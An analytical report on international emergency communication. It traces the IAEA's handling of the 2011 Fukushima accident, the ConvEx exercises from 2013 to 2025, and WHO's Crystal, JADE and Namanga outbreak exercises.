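| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 05:46 | An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 strikes off Japan's coast |
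| 06:36 | A tsunami wave floods the plant |
| 06:42 | The plant telephones NISA to report a loss of power; in Vienna, the IAEA's seismic centre alerts the duty manager |
| 07:21 | The IAEA makes contact with NISA |
| 07:45 | The plant reports that emergency cooling has failed at two reactors |
| 07:48 | The IAEA offers Japan help |
| 08:06 | The IAEA posts its first notice to governments on its restricted website |
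| 08:20 | The IAEA's emergency centre moves to full, round-the-clock operation |
| 08:30 | The first press statement appears on the IAEA's public website |
| 08:45 | A NISA message reaches Vienna, but mentions only another plant, Onagawa |
| 08:56 | A member state asks the IAEA whether Japan's reactors are safe |
| 09:45 | A second NISA message mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 10:03 | Japan's prime minister declares a nuclear emergency |
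| 15:00 | The IAEA starts answering governments' questions |
| 20:02 | The IAEA issues its first summary of conditions at the plant |
| 12 March, 00:41 | Japan posts its first severity rating, level 3 |
| 09:25 | Japan extends the evacuation zone to 20 kilometres |
| 09:43 | The IAEA sends all contact points an update on an explosion at Unit 1 |
| 15:05 | Japan raises the rating for Unit 1 to level 4 |

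NISA spoke to the public before it contacted the IAEA. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, NISA held its first press conference at 06:15, after the plant had shut down as designed but before the tsunami arrived. Anything NISA said there about the plant's condition was out of date 21 minutes later.

The agency's records conflict on when Japan's first written message arrived. The IAEA's (2011) report to its Board of Governors that June identified the notice of 08:06 as a message from NISA, while the 2015 volume also lists the first NISA message as arriving at 08:45. The agency may have posted what it had learned by telephone and received the form later. Either way, about three hours passed between the plant's first call to NISA and the message to Vienna that mentioned Fukushima Daiichi. By then the agency had already asked weather centres, at 09:39, to forecast where a release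 from the plant would travel.

Three hours is much shorter than the almost three days the Soviet Union took to confirm the Chernobyl accident. The convention probably explains only part of the improvement, because the world knew about the earthquake and Japanese officials were already briefing the press.

### Which links worked

The alarm quickly reached the right people in Vienna. The seismic centre warned the duty manager 56 minutes after the earthquake that four plants might be damaged, and the emergency centre was fully operational 98 minutes later. By mid-March, 230 staff from across the agency were working shifts there, and it stayed fully operational until 3 May. The Laguna Verde exercise of 2008 had lasted 43 hours, too short to test whether the agency had enough trained people to run the centre for more than seven weeks.

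Weather centres in Tokyo, Beijing and Obninsk also responded at once to the request for forecasts. The results did not appear on the restricted website until 17:05 on 12 March, more than 31 hours after the request.

The 08:06 notice required every government to confirm having read it. Many did not, and IAEA staff had to telephone them. The failure was familiar from communication tests, which measure governments' ability to confirm such notices.

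The contact points on the Japanese side caused more trouble. Japan had designated its foreign ministry as the 24-hour warning point and three other ministries, one of them NISA's parent, as authorities for domestic accidents. But the government gave much of the response to the prime minister's emergency headquarters and the health ministry, neither of which was an official contact for the IAEA's emergency centre. The headquarters was publishing information that other countries needed, but at first the IAEA did not receive it. Much of what the IAEA did receive was press releases in Japanese, which it translated unofficially to save time. The IAEA also found that NISA did not seem familiar enough with the manual for emergency messages.

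A communication test could not have revealed most of these problems. All four Japanese contact points could have answered a test message on time while the officials running the response had no channel to the IAEA in Vienna. Exercises in which the host government moves decisions to an unexpected office would have been more likely to reveal them. Contact improved only after Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, visited Tokyo from 17 to 19 March and the agency stationed liaison officers there.

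Japan's health ministry notified WHO's regional office within a few hours through its focal point under the International Health Regulations, and WHO passed the news to the other countries in the region.

Governments hardly used the assistance arrangements they had practised. Japan asked the IAEA for experts on 15 March, but it did not invoke the Assistance Convention, and the agency's assistance network sent no teams. Most help came directly from other governments. The Japanese government's inquiry found early confusion over how to accept it, because the country's plans contained no procedure for receiving foreign aid. Officials struggled to establish what the plant needed, and some offers of equipment had to wait until officials found someone who could operate it.

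### What the agency could say

The IAEA passed on only information that it had authenticated and verified. Staff authenticated a message by confirming that it came from an official contact point, and verified it by confirming that it was clear, consistent and understood. Neither check established whether the message was true. At 13:10 on 11 March, the plant told Japanese officials that water still covered the fuel in Unit 1. That reading came from a gauge that was not built for accident conditions, and the water had in fact fallen below the top of the fuel. A message to the IAEA containing this reading could have passed both checks.

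An 11 March entry in the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011) repeated the Japanese authorities' assurance that no plant had released radiation. In the 12 March update, Amano described the agency's role as exchanging "verified, official information" and coordinating assistance if a country asked for it. The 15 March update shows that the agency was still seeking information about the workers, the reactors and the spent fuel.

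The agency held its first press conference on 14 March, and some reporters complained that they had waited three days to ask a question. Its public websites crashed during the first weekend and at times over the following two weeks. The sites had 3.6 million visitors within six weeks, compared with 2.1 million in all of 2010. An exercise among officials using a restricted website cannot produce that much traffic.

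The IAEA's defence is that its mandate was narrow. In June 2011 it reminded its board that the plant's operator and the Japanese state were responsible for the response. The agency's tasks were to pass on official information, arrange help on request, coordinate other international organisations and inform the public. They did not include forecasting how the accident might develop or what its consequences might be.

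The mandate is a reasonable explanation for the lack of public forecasts, but the agency did have some ability to assess the accident. One of its expert teams considered how the reactors might deteriorate and what they might release. On 17 March its emergency centre estimated the release so that a weather centre in Montreal could model the spread, and a week later it posted the results on the restricted website. The agency's public briefs graded conditions at the reactors red, yellow or green. However, its data came mostly from Japan, and a mistaken public forecast could have done harm. The mandate does not explain why the agency waited three days to hold a press conference.

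### The severity rating

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an event is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times more severe than the one below. Japan first gave Units 1 and 2 a provisional level 3, the highest grade that counts as an "incident" rather than an "accident". It raised Unit 1 to level 4 later on 12 March. On 18 March it put Units 1, 2 and 3 at level 5 and Unit 4 at level 3. On 12 April it rated the whole accident at level 7.

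The last increase in the rating came 32 days after the earthquake and followed an estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped. Nobody could have made that estimate reliably on the first day. The initial level 3 rating is harder to excuse, because Unit 1 had shown clear signs of fuel damage the evening before. Rating each unit separately added to the confusion. A reader who saw the rating rise could not tell whether the plant was getting worse or officials had learned more about it. Some foreign authorities openly challenged the Japanese figures.

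### Conflicting advice to foreigners

By 15 March Japan had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave and those between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. Some foreign governments told their citizens to follow these instructions. Others advised theirs to leave the area within 80 to 100 kilometres of the plant, or a wider region that included Tokyo. One told its citizens within 250 kilometres to stay indoors with the windows closed, and one recommended iodine tablets within the same distance. At least seven made aircraft available for people who wanted to leave Japan.

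These answers come from a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which 32 governments described their advice to citizens. The agency also asked for the technical basis of the advice, but governments instead cited national policy and what was feasible. The IAEA suggests that some may have followed other governments' recommendations, and also blames the lack of information about the accident. Better data from Tokyo might have narrowed the differences, but probably would not have removed them.

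Trade rules also varied. The European Commission's screening level for goods from Japan was 0.2 microsieverts an hour, while Singapore's was five times higher. Some countries began checking non-food goods on 16 March, while others did not start until late August.

The IAEA's safety guidance already recommended that governments give consistent advice or be ready to explain the differences. The Laguna Verde exercise also aimed at consistency, but no government in it had to decide whether to fly its citizens home. The questionnaire on national measures went out on 26 March, 15 days after the accident, when most of the important advice was probably already in force. An earlier exchange would have been more useful, even if it had only shown each government what the others were about to announce.

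### Who was in charge in Tokyo

Under Japan's plan, a nuclear emergency headquarters led by the prime minister would direct the overall response. NISA would provide its secretariat, and an off-site centre near the plant would coordinate the local response. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), would deal with the reactors and report to the authorities.

The government declared an emergency more than two hours after the plant reported that cooling had failed. NISA first checked the report, and its minister then went to the prime minister, Naoto Kan, for approval. Kan had earlier asked the head of NISA to explain the plant's first notification, but he could not give any details. Kan's discussion with the minister stopped for about five minutes while Kan met other party leaders, which accounts for very little of the delay.

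Kan and a small group of ministers, officials and TEPCO staff then took charge from the fifth floor of his office, apart from the official headquarters. According to the Diet's commission, they did not always share information with that headquarters, and Kan issued evacuation orders without involving its secretariat. Fukushima Prefecture also acted separately from the national government. At 20:50 local time on 11 March, it decided to evacuate people within 2 kilometres of the plant, unaware that the government would order a 3-kilometre evacuation 33 minutes later.

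The worst confusion concerned the use of seawater to cool Unit 1. At 08:55 on 12 March the minister ordered TEPCO to inject it. A few minutes later Kan withheld approval because he worried it might restart a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody appears to have told him that the minister had given the order or that the plant was already preparing to carry it out. Workers started the injection at 10:04, and 21 minutes later the fifth-floor office told the plant's superintendent to wait. TEPCO decided to suspend the injection, but the superintendent ignored the decision and kept the seawater flowing. Kan approved the injection at about 10:55.

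On 15 March Kan learned that TEPCO wanted permission to evacuate staff. The company's president had meant only non-essential workers, but had not made clear that the others would stay. After that misunderstanding, the government and TEPCO set up a joint office at the company's headquarters. No plan had provided for this office, but it gave them a clear process for sending people and equipment to the plant.

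Communication was poor even within the plant. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a ten-year review, found that information did not pass well among the 27 people at the round table in the plant's crisis room. The public also received conflicting accounts. The government's inquiry found that four people served as NISA's spokesperson within two days, and that its staff contradicted one another at a press conference.

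### What Japan's drills had rehearsed

Japan held nuclear drills regularly. The national government was supposed to plan them every year, with NISA as coordinator, and to use the off-site centres. In October 2008, 29 months before the accident, national and local officials, TEPCO and about 600 residents took part in a drill at Fukushima Daiichi.

Fukushima Prefecture's emergency plan assumed that a natural disaster and a nuclear accident would not happen together, and Japan's training and exercises did not cover the combination. Detailed evacuation plans covered only the area within 10 kilometres of the plant, a distance that did not account for a severe accident. Officials had tried since 2006 to bring national guidance closer to the IAEA's standards, but the authorities disagreed among themselves. The government's inquiry found that one obstacle was that people living near the plants had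 heard for years that a major accident would not occur. Officials feared that planning for one would confuse residents and be very hard to explain. A drill with a large radioactive release and a mass evacuation would have raised the same difficulty.

The off-site centre stood within 5 kilometres of the plant and depended on electricity, telephones and open roads. The earthquake cut its power and communications. The deputy minister who was to run it left Tokyo at about 07:00 on 11 March and took roughly eight hours to travel 250 kilometres. The centre began partial operation at 18:20, and only one of six nearby towns sent representatives. From the next morning it lay inside the evacuation zone, so journalists could not attend the briefings it was meant to hold. Food, water and fuel ran short after 13 March. The building's designers had not allowed for radiation, which forced the staff to move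 on 15 March to a public hall 60 kilometres from the plant.

The IAEA notes that Kan's fifth-floor group also did not follow the decision process in the government's manual, although officials had practised it before the accident. The plan was to use computer forecasts of radiation doses to guide evacuations, but without power at the plant, nobody could supply the release data needed for the forecasts. Officials therefore based the first evacuation orders on the condition of the reactors.

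National guidance called for a third party to help evaluate the drills. One such evaluator was a subcommittee of a committee that advised the minister responsible for NISA, which coordinated the drills. Its members may have been strict, but they were not well placed to question the ministry's basic assumptions.

Some preparations worked. Plant staff telephoned NISA six minutes after the tsunami struck and notified most of the local authorities on their list. They could not reach the town of Namie by fax, telephone, satellite phone or hotline, and TEPCO staff went there in person two days later. The plant's crisis room was in an earthquake-resistant building with its own power and filtered air, which TEPCO had opened in July 2010. The company built it because of what it learned from a 2007 earthquake at another of its plants, so the most useful preparation at the site came from a real emergency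 rather than a drill.

### The reforms of 2011

Ministers met in Vienna from 20 to 24 June 2011 and asked Amano to draft an action plan for September. Member states adopted the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety unanimously, and many of its main actions dealt with emergency preparedness and response, according to the IAEA (2013).

The plan required the IAEA to analyse the available information during an emergency at a nuclear power plant and set out how the accident might develop, in addition to its existing role of passing on official messages. This change responded to the complaint that the agency could not explain what the Japanese data meant. In September 2013 member states made clear that the new role covered all nuclear and radiological emergencies. But the agency still depends on the country where the accident happens for most of its data, so a government that is slow to report can delay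 the assessment.

On 29 June 2011 the agency replaced the restricted website it had used during the accident with the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. The accident may have hastened the change, but officials had been planning a single platform since 2005. Japan and the other governments had to use the old system for the first months of the crisis.

In December 2011, the committee that coordinates the international organisations' response discussed the need to strengthen joint exercises, including the ConvEx series. The IAEA later revised its assistance network to cover some of the help Japan had needed, such as equipment for stabilising a damaged plant.

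Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in September 2012. Under the new rules, certain conditions at a reactor trigger evacuation within about 5 kilometres, without waiting for a dose forecast. Detailed planning extends to about 30 kilometres. The government also named contact points for each neighbouring country and made arrangements for joint press conferences.

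## 2013 to 2025: what the later nuclear exercises found

The IAEA's postponed fourth worldwide exercise took place on 20 and 21 November 2013. It was the first full test of the agency's new task of assessing how an emergency might develop. Morocco, which has no nuclear power plant, hosted it. The agency had asked countries with nuclear power programmes to reconsider hosting, but none offered.

The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) records when Morocco sent each message and when the agency passed it on, so readers can separate Morocco's delays from the agency's.

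### Two bombs and 58 countries

In the scenario, terrorists attacked Morocco with "dirty bombs", ordinary explosives packed with radioactive material. The first went off at 07:00 UTC in the port of Tangier Med, killing 38 people, injuring 420 and scattering caesium-137. Six ships then left the port without permission. That evening a second bomb killed six people in the old city of Marrakesh. The agency later judged that the scenario had not reached the threshold for notification under the Early Notification Convention, so the exercise tested the channels for sending a warning more than the legal duty to send one. Governments were still expected to share information under the agency's own standards.

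Participants knew the date but not the starting time, which let the organisers test how quickly people reported for duty. But the agency had run a communication test the day before, so the contact points had good reason to be alert.

Besides Morocco, 58 countries took part, and each chose how much to do. Of these, 34 agreed mainly to confirm messages, practise using the agency's secure website and test their advice to citizens. The other 24 also agreed to test parts of their own emergency systems, but some did so on a small scale. Luxembourg had already held a large nuclear exercise that year, and its authorities could not persuade the main national bodies to join another. Hungary's nuclear authority took part alone after an exhausting national exercise in October. France stopped after the first day.

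### How long a message took

Morocco sent its formal reports through the secure website, and the IAEA then published them there for other governments. The "valid" time below is the moment the information describes.

| Message | Valid (UTC) | Morocco submitted | IAEA published | Morocco's delay | IAEA's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at Tangier Med, radioactivity likely | 07:20 | 08:20 | 08:46 | 60 minutes | 26 minutes |
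| Caesium-137 confirmed, with casualty figures | 08:00 | 10:01 | 10:40 | 121 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Selenium-75 detected in Marrakesh | 20:15 | 20:39 | 21:00 | 24 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Explosion in Marrakesh | 20:40 | 20:58 | 21:13 | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |

The first message took 86 minutes to reach other governments, and the second took 160. Morocco accounted for about three-quarters of the combined delay. Even if the agency had published the second message instantly, other countries would have waited two hours for it.

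Moroccan evaluators traced the problem to the team that dealt with the IAEA. The team had to translate each message and get it reviewed and approved, and at times the work overwhelmed it. The evaluators recommended giving the team more staff, with some assigned to the secure website, and connecting it to the electronic log that the country's emergency centres shared.

The two evening messages were much faster, taking 45 and 33 minutes. By then the staff had been working for half a day and had already used the forms, so the morning times are a better guide to a real emergency. Even those are probably too short, because Morocco had been preparing for more than a year and had held its own drill on 3 October.

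Morocco sent much of its information by e-mail instead. The agency published 13 of these documents on the website, after delays of 12 to 206 minutes. Half took at least 133 minutes, whereas none of the four website forms had waited more than 39. One situation report described conditions at 22:03, reached Vienna at 00:10 and appeared on the website at 02:59, almost five hours after the conditions it described. Of that delay, 127 minutes were on Morocco's side and 169 on the agency's.

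Five of the seven slowest documents arrived after midnight, but so did the 12-minute document, a radiation survey of Marrakesh, so night work can't be the whole explanation. Situation reports and public statements took longer than measurements, and at least one press release had to be translated from French. The agency also blamed its own release procedure for delays in distributing its assessments.

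Some of the delays would have mattered in a real attack. The agency received a document about the terrorists' threat of further attacks at 16:16 and published it at 18:29, about two hours before the second explosion. At 19:24, more than 12 hours after the first bomb, it published data on the ships that had been in Tangier Med. The six ships that had left were bound for Chile, Egypt, Greece, Iceland, Portugal and Tunisia. Officials in those countries may have heard earlier, since the agency also used Moroccan e-mails in its summaries and contacted some governments directly.

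The grades barely reflect these problems. Evaluators chose between "excellent", "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and only the lowest grade counted as a failure, as on WHO's form. A message that arrived hours late could therefore still count as a success. Most grades were satisfactory or excellent, but participants largely evaluated themselves, and only 17 of the 26 evaluations covered how well participants had met the objectives. Rafael Martincic led the evaluation, as he had in 2008.

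### Contacts that failed

Jamaica had given the agency its contact details before the exercise, but its officials could not open the secure website. They received only one message, through the country's diplomatic mission in Geneva. They carried on by e-mail and learned that Jamaica needed to settle which office was its official contact point. In Ethiopia, the fax machines and the internet connection sometimes failed.

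The Moroccan health ministry's contact point under the International Health Regulations met the 24-hour limit for answering WHO's request to verify the event. But it could send and receive written messages only on a desktop computer, and WHO staff had to phone several times to tell it that a message had arrived. The ministry also did not hear what health measures other officials had taken at the port.

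International organisations also had a special working group for emergencies that affect aircraft and shipping. WHO tried to activate it, but "nothing happened", according to WHO's evaluation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had wanted to test the group and complained that the request came too late. By then, ICAO had withdrawn from the exercise for lack of staff. The rules did not make clear who could convene the group, so ICAO proposed giving every organisation in the joint plan the right to request this, with a time limit for the decision.

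The police agency Europol could not legally share unpublished intelligence about a terrorist attack with the IAEA or Morocco, because it had no cooperation agreement with either. Lawyers need months to negotiate such an agreement, so it was useful to discover the problem in an exercise.

### Decisions made alone

The weakest results concerned protective actions, such as telling people to stay indoors or stopping food imports. Of the 17 countries that sent in evaluations, eight listed what they would have done in a real emergency. All eight would have told their citizens in Morocco to follow the local authorities' advice, but their other measures differed. Hungary and Slovenia would have given their citizens instructions on evacuation. Hungary also listed restrictions on food imports from Morocco, while Portugal listed monitoring. Bulgaria was prepared to quarantine travellers.

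Differences like these can be reasonable, since a country with many tourists or ferries at risk has more to consider than a distant one. But governments knew little about one another's decisions. Of the nine countries that answered further questions, only one had contacted its neighbours about protective actions, and three had some information about what other countries were doing. About half had relied fully on criteria fixed in advance, and the rest had partly improvised.

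Most of the nine would wait no more than six hours for official information before acting on whatever they had. The two morning messages arrived well within that limit, but the 22:03 situation report nearly exceeded it. If Morocco's team had fallen further behind, governments would probably have started acting separately, on information from the press.

The agency compared these findings with those of 2005 and 2008. Countries had become better at exchanging information, and international organisations had made substantial progress in coordinating what they told the public. The agency attributed much of this progress to the experience of Fukushima and the changes to the organisations' joint plan that followed. It saw "not much improvement (if any)" in how states, particularly neighbours, consulted each other on protective actions.

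A plausible explanation for this pattern is that the IAEA can correct many of the faults an exercise exposes because it runs the website and convenes the organisations behind the joint plan. But it cannot make two governments agree on whom to telephone before either closes a border, so it recommended that neighbouring countries write their own protocols for consulting each other.

The design of the exercise also contributed. France made no direct contact with Morocco or its own neighbours, and suggested that the scenario gave it no reason to. Slovenia found a distant radiological attack less useful as a scenario than a power plant accident would have been. A country that faces no danger in the scenario has little reason to consult anyone, so the exercise may have understated how much neighbours would consult each other if a radioactive cloud threatened them both. But governments had also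 diverged after Fukushima, when the danger was real.

### Quick offers of help

Offers of assistance arrived quickly. Morocco asked for medical help at 11:04, and the agency faxed all contact points at 11:47. Belarus and India replied by 12:06, and eight other countries had made offers by early evening. The agency drew up a plan for a joint team from India, Turkey and Mexico.

NATO's disaster response centre cautioned that governments take much longer to offer and accept help in reality. In the exercise, an official could offer a medical team without asking a hospital to release its doctors or a ministry to pay for the flight. The response times are therefore better evidence that the request reached people than that a team would have arrived.

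More unusual requests went less smoothly. At 20:03 Morocco asked for help examining contaminated evidence from the crime scene. Almost five hours later, the agency passed the request to the US Department of Energy and the police organisation Interpol. The exercise ended without a recorded offer of help. The agency concluded that it should handle requests in smaller groups, because a single large plan takes time to negotiate while the emergency is still changing.

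### Advice for the next exercise

The agency recommended using real emergency channels in every exercise, because substitutes confuse participants and leave the real channels untested. It also wanted decision-makers to play their own parts. Senior managers from the IAEA and Morocco had done so in 2013, but elsewhere the participants were often specialists from the nuclear authority. Most countries that answered the question said they would not take unjustified measures because of public pressure. That answer deserves little weight, because the officials who gave it were under no such pressure.

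One of the better innovations was to write injects for particular countries. The organisers invented casualties from Luxembourg, whose officials had to ask where the victims were, whether they were contaminated and how to bring them home safely. The officials sent a medical team and a decontamination unit to the airport. This demanded more of a small country far from the explosion than reading situation reports did, and the agency recommended such injects for all later exercises.

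Participants disagreed about how confusing an exercise should be. Days before the start, Moroccan officials asked the French weather service to change the scenario. The service's forecast then showed the radioactive cloud moving north-west from Tangier Med, while the exercise documents had it moving north-east. ICAO objected that nobody should alter a scenario without telling all the players and controllers. Japan, two years after Fukushima, argued that early information in an emergency is insufficient and inaccurate, and that exercises must recreate this.

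Both were right, because they meant different kinds of error. If the organisers plant a misleading forecast, evaluators can watch how participants deal with it. After an unannounced change, however, evaluators cannot tell a mistake by the participants from a mistake in the script.

The agency also proposed exercises lasting several days, with neighbouring countries more involved in the preparation and real journalists taking part.

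### Hungary, the United Arab Emirates and Romania

The next three worldwide exercises returned to accidents at power plants. The IAEA's *Large-scale International Exercise Evaluating Response to a Nuclear Emergency Concludes* (2017) describes the one in Hungary, IAEA (2021) describes the one in the United Arab Emirates, and the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes the one in Romania.

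| Year | Host | Simulated emergency | Duration | Countries | International organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Morocco | Dirty bombs in Tangier Med and Marrakesh | 25 hours | 58 and the host | 9 and the IAEA |
| 2017 | Hungary | Accident at the Paks plant | 36 hours | 82 | 10 |
| 2021 | United Arab Emirates | Accident at the Barakah plant | 36 hours | 77 | 12 |
| 2025 | Romania | Accident at the Cernavoda plant | 36 hours | More than 75 | 10 |

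The later exercises were longer than Morocco's but shorter than the 43-hour exercise of 2008, so the agency had still not met its aim of simulating several days. A second night tests staffing more than the first does, and Europol could spare only one radiation specialist for the whole 2013 exercise.

The organisers made the assistance arrangements more realistic. In 2021 experts from France, South Korea and the United States went to the area around Barakah and sent back live radiation measurements, which 111 laboratories around the world helped to analyse. In 2025 teams from seven countries measured radiation in Romania from the air and on the ground. These missions tested whether foreign experts could work together and send usable data, which an e-mailed offer of help does not test. But the organisers had arranged the missions in advance, so the missions are weaker evidence of how quickly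 a government would send a team without warning.

The agency introduced a social media simulator in place of real journalists. Participants used it throughout the 2021 exercise and used an expanded version in 2025. The simulator lets organisers put pressure on press officers without frightening the public.

The Romanian exercise came closest to addressing the main weakness of 2013. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures, aiming for consistent responses across the borders. Romania has five neighbours (IAEA, 2025), so this was only a partial test, but a sensible start. The scenario also included cyber threats and challenges to the plant's physical security, in line with the 2013 advice to include security more often.

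According to the IAEA, countries had to register by 8 March, more than three months before the exercise. As in 2008, the exercise therefore did not test a response without notice. The agency had not yet collected participants' feedback when Carlos Torres Vidal, the head of its emergency centre, said on the last day that the exercise had "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation".

### Few public findings after 2013

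After each of these three exercises, the IAEA promised a report on good practices and areas for improvement. Its closing announcements included no message times, grades or failures. The 2025 report was meant to help prepare for a conference on nuclear emergencies in Riyadh that December. Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear emergency summit opens in Riyadh* (2025) reported more than 450 participants from over 100 countries. A year later, the agency does not appear to have published the exercise report.

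The agency may be circulating the findings only among officials. It labelled the 2013 report "limited distribution", and the competent authorities meet every two years to review how the conventions are working. There are good reasons for discretion, since a list of unreachable contact points or weak security measures could help an attacker, and governments may be more candid in private. But the 2013 report named countries and their failures without obvious harm. Without comparable published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether messages now move faster than they did in the Morocco exercise, or whether Bulgaria and Moldova reached the same decisions in time to act on them.

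The officials have also discussed a real crisis, the war in Ukraine. In 2022, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the competent authorities that the war was testing the framework "like never before", according to the IAEA's *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response*. None of the exercise scenarios from 2013 to 2021 had involved a nuclear plant in a war zone, where the State in which the accident happens may not control the site.

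The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs another series of exercises. The fifth, INEX-5, consisted of tabletop exercises that countries held in 2015 and 2016 to test changes made since Fukushima. The findings again included a need for countries to exchange information faster and coordinate protective measures better across borders. This agrees with the result from Morocco and makes it less likely that the unusual scenario in 2013 caused that result. INEX-6 dealt with long-term recovery after an accident, according to the NEA's *INEX-6 workshop, 50th WPNEM meeting, chart the next phase in emergency preparedness*.

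The NEA also took part in the Romanian exercise. Its task was to survey the decisions of governments outside the accident State and report the results. If the NEA can do this within hours, the survey could inform early decisions, which the March 2011 questionnaire came too late to influence.

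## 2005 to 2019: simulation exercises under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007. They require every government to report dangerous outbreaks and to maintain the basic means to detect and respond to them, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and health posts at airports. WHO at first relied on governments' own yearly reports to find out whether they had these means.

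Governments assessed themselves in these reports, and they mostly reported what they had. A health ministry could truthfully list an emergency plan and an operations centre even if nobody at the centre had read the plan. Progress was also slow, and 118 states obtained a two-year extension, to June 2014, of the deadline for building these abilities. Many were still not ready when their extensions ran out.

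In 2015 a review committee recommended that governments "move from exclusive self-evaluation" to a mixture of self-evaluation, peer review and voluntary evaluation involving independent experts. It also called for urgent in-depth reviews of major outbreaks. WHO's staff responded by proposing three voluntary tools, including exercises, to supplement the compulsory yearly report. WHO described all four tools in its 2018 guide.

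| Tool | What it examines | Who carries it out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Abilities the country has, measured by set indicators | The government | Compulsory |
| External evaluation, such as the Joint External Evaluation | Abilities the country has, measured by set indicators | Domestic and outside experts | Voluntary |
| After-action review | How those abilities worked in a real event | People who took part in the response | Voluntary |
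| Simulation exercise | How those abilities work in an invented event | The country, with outside help if it asks | Voluntary |

An exercise counts towards this system only if the health ministry sends WHO a short standard report within four weeks. WHO publishes this report, but the country decides whether to share the full one. WHO suggested that sharing results could help countries attract money from donors. Rich countries gain little from this incentive. It is reasonable for poor countries, though it may encourage their ministries to stress equipment shortages over confusion among officials.

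### Testing the contact points

WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific began testing countries well before the committee's advice. It has held Exercise Crystal every year since 2008, except in 2009, when an influenza pandemic kept the contact points busy. During the exercise, officials receive e-mails at their own desks about an invented event. They judge whether the event meets four criteria: whether it is serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, and likely to lead to limits on travel or trade. If it meets two of them, they must notify WHO. They also help prepare a notice for the restricted website that WHO uses to inform other governments.

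| Year | Invented event | Took part | Reached by telephone | Notified WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Severe respiratory illness | 18 of 27 invited | 9 | 5 |
| 2013 | Severe respiratory illness | 23 of 27 | 15 | 18 |
| 2016 | New coronavirus | 28 of 37 | 8 | 22 |
| 2018 | Deliberate release of bacteria | 30 of 37 | 25 | 26 |
| 2019 | New influenza virus | 14 of 37 | No data | 14 |
| 2024 | Oropouche virus | 35 of 37 | 21 | 20 |

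Notification improved greatly in the first decade. WHO's *Exercise Crystal* reports that five countries and areas notified WHO in time in the first year and 26 did so in 2018, although the yearly results show the five in 2011, the year of the third exercise. In 2024 only 57 per cent of participants sent a notification, so the improvement did not fully last.

Across the series, the organisers reached 99 per cent of participants by e-mail but only 64 per cent by telephone. The e-mail figure overstates how well the registered addresses worked, because it includes contact points that answered at an alternative address after the registered one had failed. The telephone figure is more worrying, because an e-mail sent at night may go unread until morning.

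These percentages also leave out countries that did not take part. In 2019 every participant notified WHO, but only 14 countries took part. At least five others stayed away because they were dealing with measles. That was a good reason, but an office too busy for an exercise might also be slow to report a second real outbreak.

Crystal also tests whether health officials consult the rest of government. In the three influenza scenarios from 2017 to 2022 for which results exist, at least 80 per cent of participants did so. Only about half did when the event was a deliberate release or a radiological accident, which a health ministry could not handle alone. Participants could consult by e-mailing a WHO staff member who played the other ministry or agency, so the exercise does not test whether, for example, a real nuclear regulator would answer a health official's request.

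WHO's European office copied the idea in 2018 under the name JADE, for Joint Assessment and Detection of Events. WHO/Europe's *Exercise JADE 2018 Report* (2019) describes a five-hour exercise in which 27 contact points dealt with contaminated tomatoes. The next exercise, in November 2019, was open to all 55 states in the region, and 46 took part, according to WHO/Europe's *Exercise JADE 2019 Report* (2020). The 2019 scenario was a new virus that spread from cats to people.

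Nearly all countries correctly concluded that they had to notify WHO (20 of the 21 that answered the question in 2018, and all 46 in 2019). But as in the nuclear exercises, the organisers had chosen events that were plainly serious enough to report. In WHO's assessment, the tomato outbreak met all four criteria and the cat virus met three.

Reaching the contact points was harder. In both years the organisers telephoned countries that had not replied to e-mails, and found that many of the registered addresses and numbers no longer worked. Some numbers led only to a switchboard. Many of the e-mail addresses belonged to individuals, so they were likely to fail when those people changed jobs. In 2018 WHO/Europe advised countries to use a shared office address instead, which costs almost nothing. A year later, none of the countries taking part for a second time had made the change.

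In 2019, 29 per cent of notifications arrived without the country's risk assessment, and many went to the wrong WHO address. The organisers directed participants to the right address and asked for the missing assessments, so the final success rate partly reflects their help. Most participants were also not immediately aware that a government unsure about an event can consult WHO in confidence before submitting a notification. Officials who do not know this may wait until they are certain, which could delay real warnings.

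Countries with the same facts disagreed about what to tell the public. WHO thought governments should publish the symptoms of the cat virus immediately, so that people would know when to seek care. Of the 41 countries that answered, 29 would have done so and 12 would have released the information "with caution". A second statement described laboratory work on the disease's origin and "deadliness"; 22 countries would have released it, 15 would have released it with caution and four would have withheld it.

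Performance in real events was worse than the exercises suggest. In 2018 WHO received 67 per cent of replies to its verification requests in Europe within the 24-hour limit, and 39 per cent in the Americas, according to its office for the Americas (PAHO 2020). In the JADE exercise that November, every contact point that the organisers reached stayed in communication. The two measures differ, but the contrast is not surprising, because JADE participants knew the date and received the facts by e-mail. In a real outbreak they must get the facts from local officials and may need permission to pass them on.

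Both series continue. The European office held JADE again in November 2024, and WHO reports that Indonesia and 30 other countries and areas took part in Crystal on 3 December 2025.

### An invented outbreak on the Kenya–Tanzania border

Crystal and JADE take place by e-mail and conference call. A much larger exercise in June 2019 sent people, vehicles and mobile laboratories to Namanga, a crossing between Kenya and Tanzania. Health ministers of the East African Community (EAC), a regional organisation that then had six members, had asked for it in March 2015. Knaggs (2019), in *Cross-Border Field Simulation Exercise Namanga One Stop Border Post*, counts it among the largest and most complex exercises WHO has managed. The exercise involved almost 300 people, including observers. Preparations took more than a year and included a tabletop exercise, eight planning meetings and training for about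 35 national staff.

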